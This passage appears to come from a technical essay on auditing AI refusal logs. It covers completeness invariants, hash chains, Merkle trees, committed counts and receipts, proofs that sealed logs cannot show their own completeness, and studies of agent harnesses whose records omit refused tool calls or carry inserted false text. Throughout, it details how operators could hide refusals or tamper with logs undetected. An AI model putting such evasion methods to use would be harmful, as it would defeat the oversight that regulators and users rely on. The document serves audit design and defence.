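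Open attempts still need interpretation, since a busy service always has some requests in progress. Under the January version's guideline, an automated check should finish within about a second, while a human review can take days. Kamimura recommends that operators document how long outcomes may take. An auditor can then copy the log, wait that long, and look up the open attempts again. Any that are still open need an explanation.

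Auditors should also count the entries themselves. The January version includes a sample of the summary that an operator would send to a regulator with its entries. It lists 145,000 attempts and 145,000 outcomes and marks the invariant as valid. That makes 290,000 entries, but the summary gives the number of events as 150,000. The figures are only an illustration, but a regulator whose software read only the "valid" mark would have accepted them.

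### What the count can and can't detect

The same ledger of 1,000 attempts shows which gaps the invariant exposes. Each row after the first makes one change to the original.

| Change to the ledger | Attempts | Answers | Refusals | Errors | Open attempts | Outcomes with no attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 930 | 55 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Delete 20 refusals | 1,000 | 930 | 35 | 12 | 23 | 0 |
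| Delete the attempts behind 20 refusals | 980 | 930 | 55 | 12 | 3 | 20 |
| Delete 20 attempts and their refusals | 980 | 930 | 35 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| File 20 refusals as errors | 1,000 | 930 | 35 | 32 | 3 | 0 |
| Receive 20 more requests and log nothing | 1,000 | 930 | 55 | 12 | 3 | 0 |

The damage is obvious if someone deletes only the refusals or only the attempts, but the invariant does not reveal the deletion of 20 attempts together with their refusals. That deletion leaves 980 attempts, still with three open, and lowers the apparent refusal rate from 5.5% to 3.6%. An operator under criticism for harmful images would more likely delete 20 attempts together with their answers, which the invariant would not reveal either.

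Kamimura acknowledges in version 04 that removing a pair preserves the invariant. To detect the removal, an auditor needs a commitment to the whole set of entries. This could be a count fixed in advance or a copy of the entries in a transparency service, which is an append-only log that returns a receipt for each statement registered in it. For the most basic deployments, Kamimura suggests keeping the entries locally and registering them once a day, which gives the operator up to a day to remove a pair before anyone outside has a copy.

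The invariant works much better against accidents. In Jing's logging test, 9.66% of the records disappeared when two processes wrote at once. If losses at that rate affected attempts and outcomes independently, about 175 of 1,000 requests would lose one of their two entries, and the check would expose all of them. About nine would lose both entries, and the check would miss them. The number losing both would probably be higher in practice, since losses cluster in busy moments and an automated refusal writes its two entries within a fraction of a second. Even so, an honest operator would learn quickly that its log was losing entries.

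The scheme cannot detect requests that never produced an ATTEMPT. In the last row of the table, the service handled 1,020 requests, but its log is identical to the original. The operator might have sent the extra requests through an older version of the software, a test server, or a special connection for a large customer, none of which wrote to the log.

Refusals filed as errors still have entries in the log, so the total is right. ERROR is meant for technical failures, not policy enforcement, but the operator's software chooses the type, and the error code and message are optional. With 20 refusals filed this way, the refusal rate drops from 5.5% to 3.5% and the error rate rises from 1.2% to 3.2%. An auditor who knows the service's usual error rate may notice the rise, but Kamimura observes that a high error rate can also come from operational problems or from users who send inputs meant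 to make the system fail. Sending the same request again could help tell a refusal from a timeout, since a refusal will usually recur and a timeout usually won't, but the draft stores only a hash of the prompt, so the auditor can't resend it.

Some requests fit none of the three outcomes. The service may answer with a warning, pass the request to a human reviewer, or produce an image but withhold it until someone has checked it. Under version 04, a request awaiting review stays open and looks the same as one whose outcome went missing. Kamimura's organisation has a companion specification with separate entries for these situations, according to *Grok Still Makes Deepfakes. GSA Wants AI Flight Recorders*, a post promoting it. Each request sent to a reviewer must later be resolved as an answer or a refusal, and one still unresolved after 72 hours counts as a violation. This would let an auditor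 distinguish slow reviews from missing entries.

Neither document provides an outcome for an answer that a filter cuts off after the user has read part of it. Logging a DENY leaves out the text the user received, logging a GENERATE leaves out the refusal, and logging both violates the invariant. An operator that streams its answers would have to add a field for the amount of text already sent, which the draft allows as an extension.

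### An untested draft, and the claims its author withdrew

Kamimura published the scheme as an Internet-Draft, a document proposed to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. Kamimura's is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed and that has no formal standing in its standards process.

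The scheme also has no track record. In version 04, Kamimura reports no known implementation outside the VeritasChain Standards Organization, Kamimura's own group. VeritasChain has published a proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the entries the draft defines. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted a bundle of these entries in any proceeding, although Kamimura described such bundles in January as "court-admissible documentation". There is therefore no evidence yet of how the scheme performs under heavy traffic, how often honest systems violate the invariant, or whether an investigator would find the entries useful.

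Version 04, from October, withdrew several stronger claims. In the August version, Kamimura wrote that logging the attempt first "prevents selective logging", in which an operator records only the safe requests. Version 04 says that the rule makes selective logging detectable among the attempts the operator registered, because an ATTEMPT without an outcome is visible, but that it can't be used to detect requests that never got an ATTEMPT. The August version also suggested that outside mechanisms, such as secure hardware that attests which software is running, could provide "complete prevention" of omissions. Version 04 still mentions these mechanisms but adds that they don't by themselves establish that every request was logged. A computer can correctly attest that it runs the approved logging software while the operator sends some requests to another machine.

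Kamimura's claims about the law also became more modest over the year. The January version had three levels of conformance and said that EU law required the highest for the largest online platforms. Version 04 only suggests similar practices and warns that following them doesn't establish compliance with any regulation. The name of the larger framework that includes the draft shows the same shift. In July, *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) offered "evidentiary-grade" decision trails and aimed for provably complete audit trails. Version 04 of the refusal draft cites the framework with a subtitle that refers only to "auditable" trails.

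The entry definitions and the invariant did not change between August and October, so logs written under the August version remain valid, but they could never do what that version claimed. The corrected account is still a reasonable case for the design. Writing the attempt first adds one entry per request, catches most accidental losses, and forces an operator to delete or falsify something to hide a refusal.

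### What an entry has to say

A matching pair of entries shows only that the system logged a refusal. The risk category, score, reason and policy are optional in the draft. An operator could file 55 refusals that contain only a type, an identifier, a time, the name of the system and a reference to the ATTEMPT. These entries would conform to the draft and satisfy the invariant, but a reviewer would not learn from them why the system refused.

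Chernov's comparison of an ordinary log with a fuller record shows what more detail can add, though in another field. It used rules for Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers and can reject a proposed change that breaks a rule. The six audit questions had the same answers in all ten decisions:

| Auditor's question | Ordinary log | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
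| Which option served it? | No | Yes |
| What else did the system consider? | No | Yes |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a permitted alternative available? | No | Yes |
| Can someone re-derive the decision and check it? | No | Yes |

The question about alternatives applies to refusals. The chatbot could decline to answer the nurse's question about a lethal dose, or it could give the maximum safe dose and the signs of an overdose. A log that contains only the refusal doesn't show whether the system considered the more helpful reply.

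The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. Chernov's prototype passed all six questions even though it identified each request only by a reference number and stored nothing about the circumstances of the decision. The re-derivation succeeded ten times out of ten, but it only repeated the last step, choosing the highest-ranked option among those that had passed the rules. It used the recorded result of each rule without checking it, so if the software had applied a rule wrongly, the re-derivation would have reproduced the error and confirmed the decision.

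Brandes's test of sufficiency is more demanding. Each of the ten questions is included because, without an answer to it in the record, a reader could not explain, limit, re-derive or challenge the decision. Brandes didn't apply the questions to refusal logs. The table below applies them to an ATTEMPT and DENY pair in which the operator has filled in every optional field.

| Brandes's question | What the two entries offer |
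|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who? | A risk category and the name of the system |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | At most a risk score |
| On what material did the system decide? | Hashes of the prompt and attachments |
| Who or what decided? | The system, the model, and whether a human took part |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | A policy identifier and a reason in words |
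| What status resulted, and where and how long does it hold? | A refusal at a stated time |
| What does the status not establish? | Nothing |
| What must stay true for the status to hold? | Nothing |
| Can someone re-derive the decision? | Nothing |
| How can someone challenge it? | Nothing |

The empty rows have practical consequences. Suppose a classifier assigns a request to the category for child sexual abuse material and the log stores that label next to a pseudonym for the user. Someone who reads the entry a year later, perhaps in a police inquiry, may take it for a finding about that person. But a program produced the label from a single prompt, which might have been a parent's question about a child's rash. A sentence stating what the label does not establish would reduce this risk. The record of who decided also doesn't separate the input classifier from the output filter or the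 model's own refusal, so an engineer who wants to correct a mistaken refusal can't tell from it which one to change.

Even if an operator fills in every field, the entries may contain no useful information. Brandes found this in the example records that came with the author's own format. A template had generated all five, and their passages on how to challenge a decision were identical, although one record concerned a disputed label and another a piece of software. One of the real statements from online platforms had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts of the case. Software can't recognise stock wording from a single record, but it can compare many records. If a log gives the same reason in the same words for all 55 refusals, an auditor should doubt that the reason describes any of them.

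Only one platform statement met Brandes's stricter reading, and it named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but didn't use. A refusal log would need similarly specific findings, such as "the user asked for an edit that removes clothing from a photograph of a real person". Kamimura advises against including the content of the prompt in the reason. A general description like the one above may still be acceptable, but operators who want to be safe will probably write "content policy violation detected", the wording in the draft's example.

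Brandes also constructed a sufficient record of a wrong decision. Software was applying a rule to flag any change to a clinical trial's main outcome measure made after patients had begun to enrol. It flagged a change made before enrolment began, because it had read the start date without comparing it to the date of the change. The record listed the rule, both dates and the software's steps, so a reader who reapplied the rule would find the mistake. None of the study's automatic checks found it. A reader of a refusal log can find such a mistake only if the record gives access to the request.

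Not every refusal needs this much detail. Brandes regards an ordinary event log as enough where nothing was in dispute. On that view, an operator could write short entries for uploads that exactly match a known illegal image and full ones for requests that called for judgment, such as those that scored close to the threshold. The operator would then decide which refusals were beyond dispute, so an auditor should sample the short entries as well.

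### Hashes, sealed originals and retention

Kamimura forbids operators to store original prompts or attached images and requires hashes in their place, so that the log does not become a collection of harmful material. A full archive of refused requests would also contain some of the most sensitive things people type, including questions about suicide, illness and crime, and anyone who stole it could use it for blackmail.

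The drawback is that a reviewer can count the refusals but can't tell from the record which ones were mistaken. If the nurse's question and a suicidal person's question both fall into the self-harm category, their entries may differ only in their times, scores and hashes.

A hash helps someone who already has the prompt. A user who complains about a refusal can supply the text, and if its hash matches an entry, the entry almost certainly concerns that text. The text must be identical, because even a missing comma produces an entirely different hash, so a failed search doesn't prove that the operator omitted the entry. If a page that the assistant fetched from the web triggered the refusal, a hash of the user's message alone doesn't cover that page.

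Hashes also protect short prompts poorly. Anyone can hash a guess and compare it with the logged hash, which security engineers call a dictionary attack, even though nobody can compute the prompt from the hash itself. In the example entries in Kamimura's draft, the prompt's hash begins with 7f83b165, and its printed digits match the hash of "Hello World!". The attached image's hash matches that of "test", and the user's matches that of an empty text. These are placeholders, but real requests can be just as easy to guess. Someone with a list of a million names and 100 common phrasings for undressing a person in a photograph could try all 100 million combinations on an ordinary laptop in minutes and learn which people other users had targeted.

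Kamimura suggests protecting the log with access controls, limits on how fast people can query it, and time-limited retention. The first two work only while the entries stay on a server that the operator or the transparency service controls. A regulator or an opposing party in a lawsuit would receive a copy, and anyone with a copy can test guesses at any speed.

A keyed hash closes most of this gap. The software mixes a secret key into the computation, so a person without the key can't test guesses. Identical prompts still produce identical hashes, so an auditor could look for prompts that several users sent and that ended in ERROR every time. That pattern suggests refusals logged as technical failures, although some prompts fail repeatedly for ordinary reasons such as their length. But if only the operator has the key, a complaining user can't check whether a prompt was logged without the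 operator's help, and the operator may prefer not to find the entry. An independent custodian could instead hold the key and run the comparison on request.

Another option is to mix a fresh random value, called a salt, into each hash. The operator could give the user the salt along with the refusal, so that the user could later prove which entry belonged to the request without exposing anyone else's. But identical prompts would no longer have identical hashes, so the auditor couldn't search for repeated errors. Kamimura discussed salts in January but didn't require them, because of the added complexity. Kamimura also wanted verification to remain possible without revealing the salt to outside verifiers, which is hard because anyone who compares a prompt with a salted hash needs the salt. However, revealing a single salt exposes only one entry, so disclosing salts case by case would do little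 harm.

Neither method lets a reviewer read the request. The operator has to keep the original for that, and the most defensible arrangement is to encrypt it, store it apart from the log and control who can open it. An outside party could hold part of the decryption key, so that the operator couldn't browse the archive and a reviewer would need a stated reason, such as a complaint or a random audit sample. The hash in the log also shows whether the decrypted text is the one the system received. An operator could still encrypt the wrong text, and nobody would know until someone opened it, which is a reason to open a few requests at random. The archive should also include the attachments, any fetched pages and the operator's instructions to the model, since the reviewer has to judge the decision on the same material the system had.

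It is unclear whether the draft permits such an archive. In January, Kamimura prohibited readable prompts inside the signed log entries, which leaves room for an encrypted copy elsewhere. But the requirement in version 04 that the original "MUST NOT be stored" rules out any copy if read literally. For some material, a ban on all copies is right regardless of the audit. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in many countries, so an operator can't keep them just so a reviewer can check its refusals.

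Encryption also makes deletion easier. The January version describes giving each user a separate key and destroying that key when the user asks for erasure. The personal data become unreadable, but the entries and their hashes remain, so an auditor can still check the invariant. If a hash was made without a salt or secret key, however, anyone who has it can still test guesses against it and may recover a short prompt after the key is destroyed. The operator can prevent this by salting the hash and encrypting the salt with the user's key, so that destroying the key also makes the salt unreadable.

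Kamimura suggests keeping voluntary logs for at least six months, records required by regulation for at least two years, and records for the highest level of assurance for at least five years. The draft sets no maximum, even though it recommends time-limited retention as a protection against guessing. An operator could resolve this conflict by keeping different parts of the record for different lengths of time. The times, types and reasons are relatively harmless and support comparisons over years, so the operator could keep them longer. The sealed originals are the most dangerous part, and the operator could destroy them once the period for complaints has passed and reviewers have judged a random sample, but keep the reviewers' verdicts.

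Deletion by date can also damage the ledger. Suppose a request arrives on 31 January, a human reviewer refuses it on 2 February, and the operator later deletes everything from January. The refusal remains without its ATTEMPT, which is the pattern Kamimura associates with fabricated outcomes. The operator should delete each ATTEMPT together with its outcome. Because this routine deletion leaves the same traces as the removal of 20 inconvenient refusals, the operator should first give someone outside the company a statement of which period will expire and how many entries of each type it contains.

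## Sealed logs and the need for a second record

A log is sealed, or tamper-evident, if later changes to it leave visible signs. Sealing a log produces a short, hard-to-forge statement about it, which an outsider can keep and use to check whether the operator has changed the log since. Someone with access to a log might edit, delete or reorder entries, cut off the end, or show one version to a regulator and another to a court. Each kind of seal exposes some of these attacks.

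### Hash chains and Merkle trees

In a hash chain, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 417 in a log records a refusal. Entry 418 contains the hash of entry 417, so if someone rewrites the reason for the refusal, the new text won't match that hash and a verifier will find the break. Deleting entry 417 or swapping it with its neighbour also breaks the chain.

But no later hash depends on the last entry, so the chain doesn't protect it. Anyone can also compute hashes, so a person who controls the whole log can rewrite entry 417 and recompute the 583 entries after it. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) describe a further weakness in their own log, which records whether a screening program allowed, flagged or refused genome-editing plans written by AI agents. Every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so if someone cuts off the last 60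 entries, the result looks like a log that was always shorter. Mixing a secret key into the hashes stops an intruder who can write to the log but lacks the key from recomputing them, but it doesn't stop an operator who has the key. In the released software, one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it. Ali and colleagues therefore claim only that the chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without that administrator's privileges.

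A Merkle tree condenses a batch of entries into a single hash. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. A change to any entry changes the root. A user who complains about a refusal can also check that the entry for it belongs to the batch without receiving everyone else's entries. In a batch of 1,024 entries, the user needs only ten other hashes to do this.

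Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured what each layer adds. Their recorder logs an agent's proposed actions and the verdict of any control that allowed or denied them. They tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the very end. The hash chain exposed edits and deletions at every position except the last entry, and exposed reordering at all ten. With the Merkle tree added, the verifier caught every edit, deletion and reordering. Neither layer caught forks, which are two different continuations of the same log, because each version is valid on its own. The verifier caught all ten forks once the recorder had published its roots externally.

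A chain always leaves its last entry exposed, so testing more positions would have moved the detection rate closer to 100% without changing the weakness. These figures therefore don't estimate how often operators get away with tampering. The Merkle tree protected the last entry because the recorder had fixed the batch's hashes before the tampering. But an operator who controls everything can rebuild both the chain and the tree without detection, unless someone else has kept the original root.

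### Sequence numbers, counts and receipts

Sequence numbers make a missing entry easier to spot, since a log that jumps from 416 to 418 has lost entry 417. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes using them in an as yet untested architecture for investigating harm caused by groups of AI agents. Separate recording components number the traffic at five points: calls to a model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegations of tasks. If a component drops an entry, the gap becomes visible as soon as the next entry arrives.

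Sequence numbers don't protect the content of an entry, and if every entry after 940 is deleted, the numbering has no gap. Their value also depends on who assigns them and when. A service that numbers requests on arrival leaves a gap if it later drops one, but a service that numbers entries only as it writes them can omit any refusal without leaving a gap. Sardianos and colleagues therefore put the numbering outside the agents' reach and keep the signing keys in protected hardware. They concede that no design confined to one organisation's systems can defeat a dishonest recorder. Comparing the log with another organisation's records can at best reveal an inconsistency.

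Recording the number of entries in a log, in a form the operator can't later change unnoticed, makes missing entries detectable. *Content Provenance Profile (CPP) Core* (Kamimura, 2026) uses this method for photographs and videos taken on phones, and it would also work for refusals. The software closes each collection of events with a seal, an entry that contains the number of events, their Merkle root (a combined hash of all of them), and the times of the first and last. An outside timestamping authority then signs a hash that covers the seal. If the seal records 1,000 events and the operator later produces only 940, the check fails.

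The seal has to include the count because the Merkle root alone may not determine it. The number of places in Kamimura's tree must be a power of two, so the software fills the empty places with copies of the last hash. Five events fill eight places as A, B, C, D, E, E, E, E, and six events ending in two identical ones would produce the same root. Bindschaedler and colleagues also duplicate the last hash in their prototype. An operator could use this to claim more refusals than it made, although an auditor who asked for all the entries would find the copies.

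A count can't detect anything that happened before the seal. Kamimura acknowledges three gaps: events that the software never recorded, events in other collections, and deletions before sealing.

Each of these protections is stronger once an outsider holds the latest hash and the count. One way to do this is to register both with a transparency service and get a receipt. The operator then can't rewrite or shorten the part of its log that the receipt covers without contradicting the service's copy. Showing two auditors different versions of the log also fails, provided both auditors check the same service and know which account there belongs to the operator. A timestamp alone gives less protection, because a timestamping authority may sign the hashes of two conflicting logs without comparing them.

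Bindschaedler and colleagues published their roots on a public blockchain instead, which helps when two organisations in a dispute never agreed on whose service to trust. They projected a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events if the recorder publishes a root every 100 events. At one event per second, the operator still has up to 100 seconds to change new entries unnoticed, and longer if it delays publication. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026), a draft standard for registers of AI systems, would require operators to publish the latest hash and entry count at least daily. A verifier that couldn't check the outside copy would have to report a failure, even if the signatures and the chain were valid.

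| Protection | Edit | Deletion from the middle | Reordering | Cutting off the end | Two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Exposed, except in the last entry | Exposed | Exposed | Missed | Missed |
| Merkle root | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed within the batch | Missed |
| Sequence numbers | Missed | Exposed | Exposed | Missed | Missed |
| Committed count | Missed | Exposed | Missed | Exposed | Missed |
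| Receipt for the latest hash and count | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed if both auditors use the same service |

The first four rows assume that the attacker doesn't recompute the hashes, renumber the entries or replace the count. An operator can do all three until someone else holds a copy, so only the last row applies to a dishonest operator, and only to entries that a receipt already covers.

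### Why a sealed log cannot show its own completeness

None of these protections reveals a refusal that was never logged, and a proof by Zhao shows why a better seal wouldn't help. The proof begins with a sound audit method, under which an auditor may call a claim supported only if it is true, and contradicted only if it is false. If the records allow neither conclusion, the auditor must call the claim undecidable.

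Zhao considers the claim that a person approved every email an agent sent. In one possible world, the agent sends emails a and b, both with approval, and logs them. In another, it also sends email c without approval and leaves it out of the log. The signed log is the same in both worlds, so an auditor who reads only that log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is that the log doesn't contain enough evidence to settle the claim.

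The same argument applies to refusals. Suppose an operator claims that its log of 55 refusals contains every refusal from March.

1. In one possible history, the system refused 55 requests and logged them all. The claim is true.
2. In another, it refused 75 requests, and 20 of the refusals never reached the log. The claim is false.
3. The same 55 entries exist in both histories, so the hashes, Merkle root, sequence numbers, count and receipts can also be the same.
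4. A method that reads only this material reaches the same verdict in both histories. Unless that verdict is "undecidable", it is wrong in one of them.

Stronger cryptography doesn't help detect an omitted refusal, because the operator computes the seals only from the entries in the log. Receipts don't help either. Zhao explicitly extends this limit to checkpoints that an independent party holds, as long as they cover only the entries that the audited party submitted.

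Zhao assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. This assumption favors operators, since their logs would be harder to trust if they could also invent actions. The more important condition is that the extra event could have happened without changing any independent record. If a mail gateway outside the agent's control logs every email, email c appears in its log and the auditor can tell the two worlds apart. To detect an omitted refusal, an auditor likewise needs an independent record that the refusal would have changed.

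A log's completeness is much easier to disprove than to support. A single authenticated refusal with no entry proves that the log is incomplete, whereas supporting the claim takes evidence that would have exposed any omission. Even an apparent omission may have another explanation. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's signed log lists three emails and the gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have failed to log the fourth, or a person may have sent it. The gateway would have to record which program sent each email to show which happened.

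### A valid seal on a false record

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HEARSAY*, searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only an append-only log written by the running program, in one case with a checksum. A language model made these judgements, and a second model from another company also found no such record in any framework. Human annotators reviewed a sample of the wider audit, but the sample didn't include this finding.

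The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a programming harness, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This result was predictable, since a hash chain only protects what the software writes, but it is a useful warning to buyers who take "tamper-evident" to mean "accurate".

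SWE-agent, another widely used programming harness, omitted material from its records without any tampering. It accepts only one tool call per turn. In one run, the model sent three calls in one reply, and the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, which the model then sent. The saved record contained neither the original reply nor the rejection, so a reader would assume that the single call was the model's first choice. SWE-agent also leaves out replies in which a call has an argument it rejects. Rejections of these two kinds were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

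SWE-agent had withheld actions that the model requested, and its record didn't show this. The request and the refusal were both missing, so nothing was left unmatched, just as the completeness invariant still holds when someone deletes both entries of a pair. If one of the three calls had been a command to delete a database, a reviewer wouldn't have learned that the model proposed it. The programmers may have regarded the refused reply as a formatting error, and Dai and colleagues make no claim about anyone's intent. They found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

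### What careful readers miss

Dai and colleagues tested whether careful readers could notice such gaps from the record alone, using 115 records of agents working on programming tasks. They copied each record and removed, changed or invented a passage in the copy. To keep the alterations subtle, they revised their method until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could no longer pick out the altered one more often than chance. The readers then judged the originals and the copies separately.

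| Reader | Altered copies it called altered | Clean originals it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human annotators, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five clean records as altered. The human annotators missed more alterations than any of the models.

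A separate test is closer to the problem of missing refusals. The researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek whether aider's records were faithful accounts of its runs. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with an omitted reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of the 14 honest ones, so it accepted incomplete records more often than honest ones. Both did far better with invented sentences, of which Claude flagged all 14 and DeepSeek 11. A clean omission may be harder to detect because it may not create the kind of contradiction within a record that an invented sentence can.

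The records were still useful for finding out what had gone wrong. The three models named the underlying software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. But when asked which of their citations had support beyond the agent's own words, they put the share 18 to 55 percentage points higher than a mechanical check did. If an auditor hears only that a language model reviewed the operator's refusal log and found it consistent, the auditor has learned little about whether the log is complete.

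### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues got much better results by comparing the harness's record with another account of the same run. They ran the agents in a sandbox that recorded every model request and reply, every process that started and every file that changed in a ledger the harness could not access. A program then compared the two accounts in both directions. Entries found only in the ledger were omissions, and entries found only in the harness's record were inventions or rewrites. Accountants call this reconciliation. For a refusal log, checking that everything in the ledger appears in the log tests completeness, and checking that everything in the log appears in the ledger tests occurrence.

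In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It correctly reported missing calls in 15 of those 84, which SWE-agent had dropped. To check whether the rules were too lenient, the researchers also compared clean records with ledgers from other runs, and the program flagged all 199 records in that check.

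An earlier test, on 115 altered records in five formats with a different model driving the agents, had more mixed results. The program found 109 of the alterations, including 43 of 44 omissions, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals under the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model, so the ledger's record of model traffic doesn't include it. Adding more exceptions left only one false alarm, but the researchers had read the records by then, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how the program would do on new ones.

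Operators who try this on a refusal log should expect to make similar adjustments, and an auditor should read the list of exceptions closely, because an omission or an invention can be hidden in any material the comparison ignores. Dai and colleagues gave a model their rules and asked it, in two rounds of 50 attempts, to add false passages that the program would accept. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record got past the original rules. A one-line repair after the first round let each passage in the ledger match only one passage in the record, and this stopped all 50 attempts in the second. Refusals are especially open to this trick because many have the same wording. An auditor has to match them one to one by identifier, or a single real refusal could appear to confirm several invented ones.

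The tests covered programming tasks of at most seven minutes. The basic design also assumes that whoever runs the sandbox is honest, which is a serious limitation for suppression records because the operator is often the party under suspicion. To address this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. But they looked up each copy by its identifier, and an operator that hid a call could also withhold its identifier. An auditor would therefore need the provider to list every call on the account.

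### Why the second record has to start with the request

A refusal has no outside effect, so a record of effects is the same whether the system refused a request or never received it. An outsider can reliably observe only the request. The second record therefore has to begin where requests enter, before they reach any component that could refuse them.

That point differs from one kind of withholding to another:

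| What the system withholds | Where the second record has to be | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| An answer, because a gateway or input filter stops the request | In front of the gateway | A request without an answer |
| An answer, because the model declines | In front of the model, with a copy of the reply | A reply that declines the request |
| An action, because the harness refuses a tool call | Between the model and the harness | A proposed call without a matching action |
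| An alert, because a rule drops it | Where events enter the monitoring software | An event that should have caused an alert but didn't |

Dai and colleagues could find SWE-agent's refusals because the refused calls had already passed through their ledger, which sat between the harness and the model. That ledger would miss a request that a filter stopped before the model ran. The five recording points that Sardianos and colleagues propose would miss it too, because the first one that applies to such a request is the call to the model.

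Refused tool calls are easier to reconstruct than other refusals. If the ledger contains a proposed command but no process started, something prevented the action. It might have been a policy, a person who declined to approve it, or a crash. Only the harness can supply the reason.

In the last variant of the previous section's ledger of 1,000 attempts, the service received 20 more requests and logged nothing about them, which no check inside the log could reveal. If an independent gateway in front of the service had given each of the 1,020 requests an identifier, an auditor reconciling the two records by identifier would find 20 requests without an ATTEMPT entry. If the operator had also invented 20 attempts to make the totals agree, both totals would be 1,020, but 20 gateway requests and 20 logged attempts would have no match.

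Mismatches also occur when the operator is honest. Software may retry a failed request automatically, a fallback can send the same request to a second model, and two computers may assign a request sent at midnight to different days. Zhao advises auditors to agree on the decision rule with the operator before they examine any records. For a refusal log, that rule should cover how to treat retries and late entries, so that nobody can invent an exception afterwards to explain away a gap.

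### Customer gateways and provider copies

A business customer can send all its requests through its own logging gateway. In the example of the bank's security assistant, the gateway would record each request before the provider's filters could stop it, and then record what came back. This is the strongest candidate for auditing the provider's log, because the provider can't write to it and Dai and colleagues have tested a similar logging proxy. But the gateway covers only one customer's traffic, so it can't show whether the provider logged refusals to everyone else.

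The bank controls the gateway, so the gateway is less useful if the auditor doubts the bank. The provider's copy of the traffic can then serve as the second record, but it omits any request that the bank's software refused before contacting the provider. In Zhao's examples, other teams in the same firm run the gateway and the authorisation server. This can catch mistakes by the agent's team, but it gives less protection against a manager with authority over all the teams.

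Whoever runs the gateway must ensure that no request can bypass it. Dai and colleagues confined each GPT-5.5 run to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. A bank whose employees can also reach the assistant through a phone app would need to cover the app too. Storage is a smaller obstacle, since the ledger needed only about 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, although the researchers' own storage method took 2.78 times.

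A second full copy of everyone's prompts would create a new privacy risk. For a completeness test, the gateway has to record only an identifier, the time and enough about the response to tell how the request ended. Zhao recommends that second records keep only the fields the decision rule requires, with limits on access and retention.

Consumer chatbots usually have no customer gateway. With Grok, the same company built the model and ran the service, so there was no separate provider with a copy of the traffic either. An independent record would have to come from the users' side or from a component an outsider could verify.

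### Client receipts, bills and attested hardware

A service could give each user a signed receipt as soon as a request arrives, before any filter runs. The receipt would contain an identifier, the time and a hash of the request, and the user's app would store it. If the user complained and the log had no entry with that identifier, the receipt would prove the omission. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, already does something similar. A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time.

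An operator that wanted to hide a request could refuse to issue the receipt. The app would have to treat a missing receipt as a fault and alert the user, but the operator usually writes the app too. Many users would also lose their receipts or never look at them, and those who came forward would mostly be people with a complaint. Receipts could therefore reveal individual missing entries, but a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the rest of the log was complete.

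Bills are convenient because they already exist, but they are a poor record of refusals. The provider writes them, free users don't get any, and customers are more likely to dispute a charge for something they didn't receive than to report a missing charge. Bills also leave out refusals that the provider doesn't charge for, which include some of Anthropic's. They are more useful for checking whether the log includes every answer. If customers paid for 9,000 answers and the log contains only 8,500, the operator has to explain the other 500. That could help expose a company that hides harmful answers to make its safeguards look better.

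Hardware attestation lets an outsider check which program a computer is running. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest it as a future extension of their recorder. The logging gateway would run inside a protected part of the processor, which would sign a measurement of the software there. An auditor could then compare the measurement with a published version of the gateway instead of trusting the operator not to have disabled the logging. The researchers haven't built this, and they warn that a stolen attestation key or a channel outside the protected area could still defeat it.

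Users' software could make it harder for the operator to divert requests to another machine by encrypting each request so that only the attested gateway could read it. The operator could still block encrypted traffic, but it couldn't choose which requests to drop by reading them before the gateway logged them. This would protect only users whose software required the encryption.

### Listing every entrance

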